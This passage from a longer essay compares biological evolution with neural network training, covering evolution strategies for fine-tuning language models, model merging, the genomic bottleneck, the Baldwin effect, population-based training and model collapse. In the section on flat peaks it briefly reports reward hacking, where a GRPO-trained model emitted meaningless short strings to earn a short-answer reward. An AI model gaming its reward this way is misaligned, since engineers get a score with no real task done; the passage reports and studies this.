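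Gradient training needs a loss that changes smoothly as the weights change. The number of Sudoku puzzles a model solves stays the same under tiny changes to the weights and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by changing the probability of each answer, which does vary smoothly. Random mutation needs only the score, so it can use the number of solved puzzles directly.

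### What blindness costs

Suppose a network has *n* weights. A computer can estimate the gradient of the loss by perturbing the weights in *k* random directions, measuring the slope of the loss along each, and adding the directions together, each multiplied by its slope. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures how good the estimate is. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

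Random directions in a space of very many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so treat them as exactly so, and imagine extending the *k* directions to a full set of *n*. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between the gradient and all *n* directions add up to 1. The directions are random, so none has a better chance than another of lying close to the gradient, and each squared cosine averages 1/*n*. The estimate is the true gradient with *n* − *k* of its components missing. It retains *k*/*n* of the squared length, which is also its squared cosine with the gradient:

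cos²θ ≈ k/n.

With thirty perturbations of a billion weights, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.00000003, so the cosine is about 0.00017. The estimate is within a hundredth of a degree of perpendicular to the gradient. Even a cosine of 0.5 would take 250 million perturbations.

### Thirty copies of a language model

In 2025, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using an evolution strategy with a population of 30. Earlier evolution strategies had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with only millions of weights. By the arithmetic above, such a small population should be useless for a language model. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) credits Qiu and colleagues with showing that it can work.

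At each step, the computer scores 30 copies of the model, each with different random noise added to its weights. It converts each copy's reward into the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the 30. It multiplies each copy's noise by that number, averages the results, and moves the original weights a short way in the direction of that average. Then it discards the copies.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 37 from 3, 4 and 25 (3 × 4 + 25). Averaged over Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion, the evolution strategy improved on the original models by 36.4%, compared with 17.9% for PPO and about 21% for GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods. GRPO, which is now standard, has the model answer each question several times and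 uses gradients to make the better-than-average answers more probable. The smallest Qwen model reached 14.4% accuracy with the evolution strategy and 0.3% with either PPO or GRPO. The evolution strategy usually matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many evaluations of training examples.

Inventors of a method tend to get good results from it, so an outside comparison is worth more. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks separately, again with 30 copies. Their accuracies, in per cent, show a much smaller advantage:

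| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Training with the method can also make a model forget earlier skills, which these scores do not measure. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that models trained this way lost much of their earlier ability, and attributed this to weight changes that were far larger and more widespread than GRPO's. When Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in sequence, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose slightly with GRPO. However, its score on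 a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. They also trained a smaller Llama model once with each method, and it forgot more with the evolution strategy. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as it learned the other three tasks, whereas GRPO preserved the skill.

Thirty copies are enough to teach the model, and the calculated cosine is also correct. Dailey and colleagues show how both can be true by splitting each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. With *n* weights, *k* copies and step size α, the expected movement along the gradient is α, whatever the number of weights, and the sideways movement is about α√(*n*/*k*). For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times the movement along the gradient, which is why the cosine is so small. A larger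 population reduces the sideways movement but doesn't change the expected movement along the gradient.

The sideways movement does harm only if the reward falls off in those directions. Leaving out measurement noise and the effect of curvature on the scores, the expected gain from one step is

α‖g‖ − α²tr(Q)/2k,

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope and tr(Q) the downward curvature added up over all directions. Suppose that the slope is 1, α is 0.01 and the total curvature is 3,000. With 5 copies the step gains 0.01 and loses 0.03, so the model gets worse. With 30 copies the loss drops to 0.005 and the model improves. With 300 copies the net gain is 0.0095, and no population, however large, can push it above 0.01. Dailey and colleagues measured the same levelling-off on a Sudoku task, at about 30 copies.

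A low total curvature is plausible if few directions matter to the task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that fine-tuning a pretrained model in a space of far fewer dimensions can work about as well as fine-tuning it in the full space. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case: Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating 13 parameters. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used an evolution strategy to improve models' reports of whether they knew the answer to a question, and traced most of the improvement to a sparse set of large weight changes. If only 1,000 directions affect performance on a task, errors in the rest have no effect on it. Within those 1,000, thirty samples give a cosine of about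 0.17, which is poor but workable.

The movements of the weights fit this account closely. If nearly all directions are flat, the weights should follow a random walk and move a distance of α√(*Tn*/*k*) in *T* steps. For the first task in the sequence, with 100 steps and 4 billion weights, the formula gives about 87, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. GRPO reached similar accuracy but moved the weights by only 1.0, in a direction almost at right angles to the first. But directions that are flat for Countdown may not be flat for general knowledge, which would explain the forgetting.

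It is less clear how much of this is due to pretraining. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining a language model with an evolution strategy was feasible only with very large populations. But Dailey and colleagues also used just 16 copies to train a network of 60,000 weights from a random start to recognise handwritten digits. Pretraining therefore can't be the whole explanation, although reading digits is an easy task and the network was more than 100,000 times smaller than their language model.

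Most surprisingly, they found that partway through training, all 30 copies were regularly worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. In a space of billions of dimensions, random perturbations of a given strength all have almost exactly the same length. Curvature therefore worsens every copy by about the same amount, and the remaining differences between copies still indicate which directions are better. A rule that accepted only copies better than the model would have stopped at this point. When Dailey and colleagues instead moved the model a short way towards the best of the 30 copies, it improved, but more slowly than with the weighted average.

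### Recombination

Sexual reproduction is another source of variety in organisms. It combines genes from two parents, so a gene finds itself in a new combination in almost every generation. It also breaks up good combinations, as the example of the mismatched genes showed, so biologists have long debated why it is so common.

Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, proposed that sex favours genes that work well in many combinations. Suppose the usual version of a gene gives a fitness of 1.1 in every combination. A rare new version gives 1.3 alongside a partner gene that a quarter of the population carries, and 0.9 otherwise. In an asexual population, offspring inherit the 1.3 combination intact, and it takes over. If sex shuffles the genes thoroughly, the new version averages only 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.0, which is below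 1.1, so it dies out. The sexual population loses the best combination but keeps the version that works equally well in all of them.

In *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), Chastain, Livnat and colleagues restated this in terms of learning. They treated each gene as a player in a repeated game, the versions of the gene as the player's moves, and the organism's fitness as a payoff shared by all players. Under weak selection, the frequencies of the versions change as if each player were using the multiplicative weights algorithm, a standard method in computer science that multiplies the probability of each move by a factor that grows with the move's average payoff. This average is taken over the combinations in which the version occurs, so it is the quantity that sex would favour according to the earlier theory. Chastain and colleagues also showed that the algorithm balances past performance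 against keeping the options varied, and suggested that this helps to explain the genetic diversity of sexual species.

Critics accepted most of the mathematics but disputed its interpretation. The proof assumes that versions of different genes occur together only as often as chance would predict. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, showed that selection breaks this assumption. They then proved that the match holds for the frequency of each gene version without this assumption or weak selection, but concluded that the match implies nothing further about the population. Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2015), in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, found that the same dynamics almost always end with a single version of each gene, which considerably weakens the claim about diversity. The multiplicative rule is also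 close to the replicator equation, which describes asexual populations just as well, so the part of the result specific to sex is the averaging over partners.

Dropout, a training technique, does something like that averaging. At each training step the computer switches off a random selection of a network's units, often half of them, so no unit can depend on particular others being present. In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues cited the theory about sex as a motivation. A unit has to be useful in many thinned networks, as a gene has to be useful in many bodies. But dropout involves no parents and no exchange between individuals. All the thinned networks share one set of weights, and backpropagation still computes every change to them.

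Model merging combines parent models. In its simplest form, engineers average the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Hoy and colleagues did this with the models they had trained by evolution strategy and by GRPO, trying mixtures of 25%, 50% and 75%. Accuracy did not collapse at any of these mixtures, and some did better than both parents. Two networks trained from different random starts usually merge badly because different units may do the same job in each, much as two species with differently arranged chromosomes cannot produce fertile young.

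Repeatedly averaging models within a population soon makes them almost identical, whereas sexual recombination shuffles whole genes and leaves their frequencies unchanged. A child receives each gene whole from one parent or the other and can pass it on intact, but a merged model receives half of each parent's change. If a fine-tuned skill depends on one weight rising by 0.4, and the other parent's weight did not change, the merged model's weight rises by only 0.2.

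### Flat peaks and valleys

Because mutation keeps adding variety, a population occupies a region of the fitness landscape instead of a point, and its average fitness depends on the whole region. If mutations scatter individuals around a peak with variance σ² in every direction, average fitness is σ²tr(Q)/2 below the peak. The mutated copies in an evolution strategy are worse than their parent by the same amount on average.

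Suppose one peak is sharp, with a height of 1.0 and a curvature of 8, and another is flatter, with a height of 0.9 and a curvature of 2. A population with a variance of 0.01 averages 0.96 on the sharp peak and 0.89 on the flatter one. With a variance of 0.05, the averages are 0.80 and 0.85, so the population does better on the flatter peak. Gradient ascent on a single network would climb the nearer peak, whatever its width.

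Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) demonstrated the effect in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*. Their organisms were small computer programs that copied themselves with errors. Programs that evolved at a low mutation rate copied themselves faster than programs that evolved at a high one. But when the two competed at a high mutation rate, the slower programs could win because a larger share of their mutated offspring still worked. For example, if a fast program makes two copies an hour and 30% of them work, it produces 0.6 working copies an hour. A slow program that makes 1.5 copies an hour, of which 60% work, produces 0.9.

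An evolution strategy should share this preference for flat regions, since its score comes from a cloud of perturbed models. Qiu and colleagues offer this as a reason why their method resisted reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the engineers wanted. When they rewarded a model for short answers, it sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols under GRPO with little or no penalty for departing from the original model, but not under the evolution strategy. Such tricks may occupy narrow peaks that a cloud of models averages away, but this is a conjecture from one model and one task, and a trick need not be fragile. The preference for flatness also requires a landscape whose curvature varies from place to place. On a perfectly quadratic hill, averaging lowers every point equally, so the cloud climbs in the same direction as a single model would.

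A spread-out population of perturbed copies can also cross dips in the score that would stop a single model. When Dailey and colleagues moved their model's weights in a straight line, its Sudoku score jumped up and down over distances much smaller than their usual perturbations. With perturbations four to ten times smaller, some copies did beat the parent, but training was slower because the jumps obscured the overall slope. Perturbations that were too large also failed, because a copy's score was then a poor guide to scores near the parent. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* proves that, as networks grow, the update approaches the ordinary gradient if the noise in each weight shrinks faster than 1/√*n*. The total length of a perturbation then shrinks to zero, and the method can no longer average over jumps in the score.

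A large natural population can also cross a fitness valley through a few less fit members, while its average member stays out of the valley. Suppose that a million asexual organisms need two mutations to reach a higher peak, that the intermediate form has a 1% disadvantage, and that each mutation occurs once in 100,000 births. Selection removes the intermediates about as fast as mutation creates them, which leaves roughly 1,000 alive at any time. One of these acquires the other mutation about once in 100 generations. If the double mutant has a 5% advantage, perhaps one in twenty of its lineages avoids dying out by chance, so the population starts up the higher peak after about 2,000 generations. A population of 1,000 would need about two million.

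### Whether training counts as selection

Arthur answers the objection that SGD's changes are not random by saying that counting a biased search as cumulative selection "seems to do little harm". He compares it to selective breeding, which meets Lewontin's conditions without being natural selection. The comparison fails because the objection is about how variation arises. A pigeon breeder chooses which birds reproduce but does not make helpful mutations more frequent, so the variation is still blind. SGD uses the gradient to compute a change that should reduce the loss, and does not select among variants afterwards.

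He has a better reply to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that only populations undergo natural selection. He points out that a diner can select a dish from a single copy of the menu, so selection requires several options but not several individuals. That seems right for Dawkins's lock, whose wheels turn through many letters and stay on the matching ones. The options are harder to find in SGD, which computes one change and applies it.

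Whitelam and colleagues' network depended on rejecting mutations to learn, because if they had kept every mutation regardless of its effect on the loss, the network would have changed at random and learned nothing. SGD keeps every step. It also trains a network when engineers calculate the gradient from all the data at once, which removes the only randomness in the steps. Arthur sees a form of retention in SGD because its steps become smaller near an optimum, so good states last longer than bad ones. But steps also become smaller at a saddle point or in a shallow dip where the loss is still high, and a network can stay there for a long time too. SGD lowers the loss because of the direction of its steps, and the time it spends in each state is a by-product.

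Evolution strategies are closer to selection. Their perturbations are blind, so all the information about how to change the model comes from comparing the copies. The update is the covariance between a copy's standardised reward and its noise, which has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation. However, no copy leaves descendants, because the computer discards all 30 and creates new ones by adding noise to the updated model. This also restores the full variance each time, whereas natural selection would have reduced it.

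Selection can act on directed variation. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, often ones that can reasonably be expected to improve them, and tests then determine which programs the next round builds on. These systems involve selection, however well-informed the proposals are, because variants compete for successors. An ordinary run of SGD has no competing variants, so it is better described as optimisation by directed change.

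## Inheritance: what is passed on

Useful changes accumulate only if the next generation keeps them, whether they came from random mutation or from a gradient. A finch's offspring inherit its genes but not the skills it learned, whereas copying a trained network's weights also copies everything the network has learned.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with the size of a complete wiring diagram of the brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome,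 even if the genome encoded nothing else and the list left out connection strengths.

A very small animal does not have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect would need only about 90,000 bits, a tiny fraction of what its genome can hold. Its wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

Engineers can copy a network without compressing it. A language model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, about twenty times as much data as a human genome, and a copy of the file reproduces every weight exactly. When engineers fine-tune the copy for a new task, they start with all of those weights.

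*Lost in translation* makes a similar calculation for the brain and concludes that much of its functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. The calculation shows only that a genome can't specify an arbitrary pattern of 10¹⁴ connections, and the brain's pattern may be far from arbitrary. A single rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to specify a grid of any size, identical in every individual.

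The genome can also specify a process that finds a good arrangement. As Erden and Faltings describe, a developing brain grows too many connections and then prunes the weaker ones, so the genome needs to specify how to grow and prune connections but not which ones will remain.

### The barrier between body and germ line

A finch could not pass on what it had learned even if its genome were much larger. In most animals, a separate line of cells, the germ line, produces the eggs and sperm. When a finch learns to crack a new kind of seed, connections in its brain change, but the DNA in its germ cells does not. No known mechanism could turn a changed connection into DNA that would make a chick grow the same connection. The biologist August Weismann argued for this separation in the late nineteenth century, against the older belief that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Biologists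 call such inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

The barrier has exceptions. Bacteria have no germ line, and some store pieces of an attacking virus's DNA in their own genome, which protects their descendants against the same virus. (The resistance that Luria and Delbrück studied did not arise this way.) Animals sometimes pass on chemical marks that affect how active a gene is. But nobody has shown that animals pass learned skills to their offspring through their genes.

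A neural network has no such barrier. Training changes the weights, and copying reproduces them, so inheritance is Lamarckian unless engineers prevent it. The same weights carry both inheritance and memories, which an animal stores in different kinds of matter. This is one reason Buckman could compare the weights to a genome while Patel insisted that they are a brain.

### The genomic bottleneck

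Many animals can do a lot before they have had time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like their biological parents'. Zador concludes that the genome passes on much of an animal's behaviour in compressed form, as rules for wiring the brain. He uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on what the genome can pass on.

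He also suggests that the bottleneck is useful because only fairly general rules fit through it, so the details that suited one ancestor in one place drop out. He cites a lungfish genome more than 40 times the size of ours as evidence that the limit is not forced on animals. That evidence is weak, because much of the DNA in very large genomes is repetitive and adds little information.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, using a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. Each unit in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights.

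The large network started with random weights and was trained briefly on its task. The small network was then trained to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. This approximation replaced the large network's weights, and training began again from there. The test on handwritten digits repeated this cycle 500 times.

In that test, a small network with 1,973 parameters generated a large network with 636,010. The generated network recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for a random one. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so it depended on how the weights were arranged, not just their values. With only 613 parameters in the small network, accuracy was still 79%. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, a network compressed 92-fold started at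 76%, and full training reached 89%.

It is less clear whether the compressed form holds general knowledge. The network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, but the one compressed on photographs helped with house numbers. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only its first layer, the new network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the same layer uncompressed. Transferring the last two layers, however, slowed learning. The early layers probably detect edges and textures, which are useful for most pictures, while the last layers distinguish cats from cars.

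Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah learned to move. When rewarded for moving forward, cheetahs controlled by networks trained in the usual way often tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs. Those controlled by networks generated from a genome about a fifth of the network's size ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by half, both groups did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much faster because the others had to unlearn tricks that no longer worked. This fits Zador's suggestion, though the evidence comes from one simulated body and a few training runs.

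These experiments show that a skill can fit into a very small description, but not that natural selection could find that description, because the small network learned directly from the trained weights of the large one. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of Lamarckian evolution and is biologically unrealistic.

### Settings for a learner

A small genome can't hold a list of an adult's memories, but it can pass on skills. In the digit experiment, fewer than 2,000 numbers were enough to specify a network that could read digits before any training, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Patel's argument from the size of the genome therefore doesn't show that evolution produces only the settings for a learner.

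The inherited and learned parts of a single ability are often hard to separate. Some cells in a rat's brain fire only when the rat is in a particular place, and together they form a map. A map appears the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make one is innate. The map's content depends on where the pup goes, so no genome could supply it. The claim about settings holds for the content of the rat's map but not for the deer mouse's burrow. We can't tell by counting bits whether a given human desire is more like the map or the burrow, because that depends on how humans develop.

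A network that starts from random weights has to acquire both what an animal would have inherited and what it would have learned, so Zador thinks "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for training as "supervised learning". This puts training between evolution and learning within a lifetime, where Amodei also placed pretraining.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can influence what a species inherits even though animals do not genetically pass on what they learn. An animal that learns a useful skill is more likely to survive and breed, especially if its genes make the skill easier to learn. Over many generations, selection can make part of the skill innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

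Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated 1,000 organisms with 20 genes each to show how learning can guide evolution. Each gene controls one connection in a small network, and the network is useless unless all 20 connections are right. A gene can set its connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it open for the organism to learn. At the start, a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are open.

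Learning is pure guesswork here. An organism tries random settings for its open connections, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits on the right combination. Its fitness is

1 + 19n/1000,

where *n* is the number of tries it has left. An organism that is right from birth scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. The offspring inherit a mixture of two parents' genes, and an open gene is still open in the offspring whatever the parent learned.

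Without open genes, only one of about a million combinations works. Every other combination has the same fitness, even one with 19 of the 20 genes correct, so selection can't favor combinations that are closer to the working one. If the working combination did appear in an organism, mating with an ordinary one would usually break it up.

With learning, fitness rises gradually with the number of correct genes instead of jumping only when all 20 are correct. An organism with 10 correct genes and 10 open ones needs about 1,000 guesses on average, so it often succeeds before its tries run out, and its expected fitness is about 8. With 11 correct genes and 9 open ones, expected fitness is about 12. Selection can therefore favour each additional correct gene. Only about three organisms in the first thousand have no wrong genes (0.75²⁰ is 0.003), but that is enough for selection to start. In the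 simulation, the wrong genes soon died out and the correct ones spread.

Many open genes remained, however. An organism with five of them finds the answer in about 32 guesses and has a fitness of about 19.4, so fixing all five would raise its fitness by only another 3%. Once learning is quick, genetic differences have little effect on fitness, and selection on them is weak. Learning could therefore slow evolution on a landscape that was already smooth, but Hinton and Nowlan chose a landscape on which it helps as much as possible. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) adapts their simulation to argue that cooperation can guide evolution in a similar way.

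Midler and Vazquez (2026) applied the same principle to larger networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They briefly trained each network in a population by gradients, then scored it. The best networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights the parents had *before* training, plus random noise, so training affected only which networks had offspring.

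The evolved networks were bad at their tasks. After 2,000 generations, networks for balancing a pole kept it up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones. On a task of matching things with their attributes (a canary can fly, for instance), the error stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations. But the evolved networks learned the matching task far faster. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved.

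This is about as close as an experiment has come to settings without a mind. By contrast, Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed photograph network performed well before training but then improved no faster than an ordinary network at the same level of accuracy. The results probably differ because the experiments tested their networks at different times. Shuvaev and colleagues looked for weights that worked immediately, while Midler and Vazquez rewarded performance after training. Animals have to survive both infancy and adulthood, so selection should favour some innate ability and some ability to learn. The form of the genome may also matter. In *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, Tonelli and Mouret (2013) found signs that evolved networks learn better when a simulated developmental process builds them than when genes list their connections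 one by one.

The result needs more testing. The journal eLife published it but assessed the evidence as incomplete. One reviewer suspected that the evolved networks had learned no categories and merely represented every item differently, which would make the later training easy. The reviewer also considered the algorithm a rediscovery of earlier work and rejected Midler and Vazquez's description of Hinton and Nowlan's simulation as Lamarckian. The reviewer is right on that last point, because a gene left open to learning is still open when it is inherited. With 100 passes of training per generation, a single line of descent also used 400,000 passes to save about 1,450, which is worthwhile only if a great many later networks start from the result.

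Neither experiment reproduces animal inheritance, which has both a barrier between body and germ line and a bottleneck that limits how much information is passed on. Midler and Vazquez included the barrier but passed on every weight, while Shuvaev and colleagues included only the bottleneck.

### Copying weights and perturbing settings

Engineers training a network have no reason to keep the barrier, and *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that works without it. Training depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, that gradient descent does not adjust. Engineers traditionally found good settings by running many complete trainings with different ones, or by running one training after another and adjusting the settings each time.

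Population-based training does this within a single round. Many networks train at the same time by gradient descent, each with its own settings. The algorithm periodically compares their performance and replaces the weights and settings of a poorly performing network with those of a better one. It then randomly perturbs the copied settings or draws new ones, and training continues.

The method of Jaderberg and colleagues combines Lamarckian inheritance of the weights with blind variation in the settings. They place it close to earlier "Lamarckian evolutionary algorithms" that did the same. The population meets Lewontin's conditions because the networks differ, the better ones leave more copies, and the copies resemble the originals. Unlike in the finches, most of the improvement happens between rounds of copying.

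A small example from the paper shows why passing on the weights helps. Two networks each have two weights that start at 0.9. The true score is 1.2 minus the sum of the weights' squares, so it is highest when both weights are 0. Training can follow only a substitute score, in which a network's settings determine how much each weight counts. One network's settings ignore the second weight, and the other's ignore the first. Trained separately, each network brings one weight to 0, leaves the other at 0.9 and finishes with a true score of 0.39. If one network instead copies the other's weights partway through, and its own settings count the weight that the other neglected, it keeps the progress on one weight and starts to reduce the second, so it can approach the maximum of 1.2. Using either network's settings throughout would not achieve this.

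The method therefore finds a schedule of settings rather than a single choice. Jaderberg and colleagues reported faster learning and better final results in several video games, and improvements in machine translation and image generation. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) later described a version that works with any network or training procedure, and its use in training a system that synthesises speech.

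The comparison between networks can use the score that engineers care about, even when that score has no gradient. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy. A high learning rate may give poor results at first and better ones later, so a network that uses it can be replaced before the benefit appears.

### Three speeds of adaptation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much time Lamarckian inheritance saves when the environment changes. In the model, every individual chooses one of two actions, *a* or *b*. In each generation the environment favours the same action for everyone, *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise. Individuals who chose the favoured action leave *m* offspring, and the rest leave none.

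If a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses *a*, the lineage multiplies by *mf* in some generations and by *m*(1 − *f*) in the others. Its average growth, measured in logarithms, is

ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is greatest when *f* equals *p*. If *a* succeeds 80% of the time, the best lineage has 80% of its members choose *a*. A lineage that always chose *a* would do better in most generations and die out in the first bad one.

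Suppose that *p* has long been 0.5 and suddenly becomes 0.8. Nearly everyone belongs to a lineage with *f* = 0.5, but one individual in a million happens to belong to a lineage with *f* = 0.8. Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only because the rare lineage spreads. Its advantage in growth is

Δ = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193,

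so it gains on the common lineage by about 21% per generation. To make up a deficit of a million to one at that speed takes about ln(10⁶)/0.193, or 72 generations. Until then the population as a whole barely improves.

Lo and Zhao measure progress by how much less the population grows than it would with the best possible behaviour. In the long run this shortfall shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2Δ, here 0.385 per generation. The rate has a factor of two because the shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the optimum, and that distance shrinks at rate Δ.

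Under Lamarckian evolution, the common lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the new optimum, and its offspring start from there. With λ = 0.25, for example, *f* rises from 0.5 to 0.575 and then to about 0.63. The long-run rate is −2 ln(1 − λ), which exceeds the Darwinian rate only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 17.5%. λ combines how much an individual learns with how faithfully its offspring inherit the result, so the germ-line barrier is equivalent to λ = 0.

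The 17.5% threshold applies only to the long-run rate. When the adapted lineage is rare, learning below that threshold can still reduce the loss sooner than selection does. With λ at 10%, the Lamarckian rate is 0.21, but learning starts at once and cuts the loss to 1% of its original size in about 24 generations. Selection alone takes about 84, most of which pass before the rare lineage becomes common.

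In agent-directed evolution, the third mechanism, the common lineage also produces *n* variants of its behaviour each generation. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. If ρ is 1, a single variant adds 2 to the long-run rate and ten variants add about 5.9. If ρ is 0.5, the variants add at most 1.39, however many there are. When each variant uses resources, the most efficient policy is to try more variants on easy problems and fewer on hard ones, because extra attempts at a hard problem gain little.

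Lo and Zhao simulated a change from 0.4 to 0.6, with one individual in 10,000 adapted at the start, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. The average number of generations needed was:

| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The model's assumptions account for much of this difference. It has no mutation, so if no adapted individual exists at the start, Darwinian evolution never adapts. In a real population, new variants would keep appearing, and many small mutations could gradually shift the common lineage's behaviour, as in Lande's equation. In the model, learning and every variant always move towards the optimum, so no lineage learns something false and passes it on. (If the evaluator has the wrong target, extra variants only bring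 the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner.) The environment changes once and then stays the same, so nobody inherits an outdated lesson. A generation also takes the same time under every mechanism, unless the variants have to be tested one after another.

The delay for a rare lineage is the most robust part of the result, because it follows from how selection works and needs no assumption about learning. The ranking of the three mechanisms is much less secure, because it assumes that learning is reliable, which anyone comparing real systems would need to establish.

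### Culture as a second channel

Animals can learn from one another, so they can pass on what they learn without any change to their germ line. Young chimpanzees in some groups learn to crack nuts with stones by watching older ones. People also have speech and writing, and their culture can preserve a discovery for centuries after its discoverers have died. Some writers regard culture as the main cause of the human leap in capability.

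Cultural inheritance is Lamarckian, since people pass on what they acquired during their lifetimes, but it works differently from copying weights. A pupil who learns a recipe from a cook watches, listens and practises, and ends up with brain connections that differ from the cook's but produce a similar dish. Whatever the cook fails to show or mention may be lost. But a pupil can learn from several cooks, related or not, and can take up a new recipe at any age. A habit can spread even if it leads the people who adopt it to have fewer children.

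Distillation is the closest counterpart in machine learning. Engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. This works even when the two have entirely different architectures, so that the weights could not be copied. The student is usually trained on the teacher's probabilities, not just its answers. For a badly written 7, the teacher might assign 90% to 7 and 9% to 1. The student can then learn that this 7 looks like a 1, which it could not learn from the correct label alone.

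When a model trains on text that another model has written, it receives only the finished words. This conveys less information than distillation, and rare things can get lost. Suppose that people mention a certain fact in one document in 10,000, and that a model's output matches this rate exactly. If a new model trains on 10,000 of that model's documents, the chance that none of them includes the fact is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a third model trained only on the second one's text could not recover the fact. This kind of chance loss is drift. Researchers call its advanced stage, in which a line of models has lost most of its variety, model collapse.

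Drift does this damage only if each generation learns from nothing but the previous one. Human cultures keep libraries, and engineers can keep the original human text in the training data. Engineers can also select which outputs the next model learns from, much as people stop passing on recipes that don't work. If a model writes a hundred solutions to a programming problem and the next model trains only on those that pass the tests, the second model may do better than the first.

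A new language model therefore inherits much even when its weights start out random. Most of its pretraining text comes from human culture, and a growing part of the text on the internet comes from earlier models, including those of rival companies. This makes descent hard to trace when we treat *models as organisms*. Fitness requires a count of offspring, such as a finch's chicks. If a model's sentences make up a thousandth of the training data of fifty later systems, it has no definite number of offspring, so its fitness is undefined.

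## Fitness and loss: what the signal measures and how much it tells

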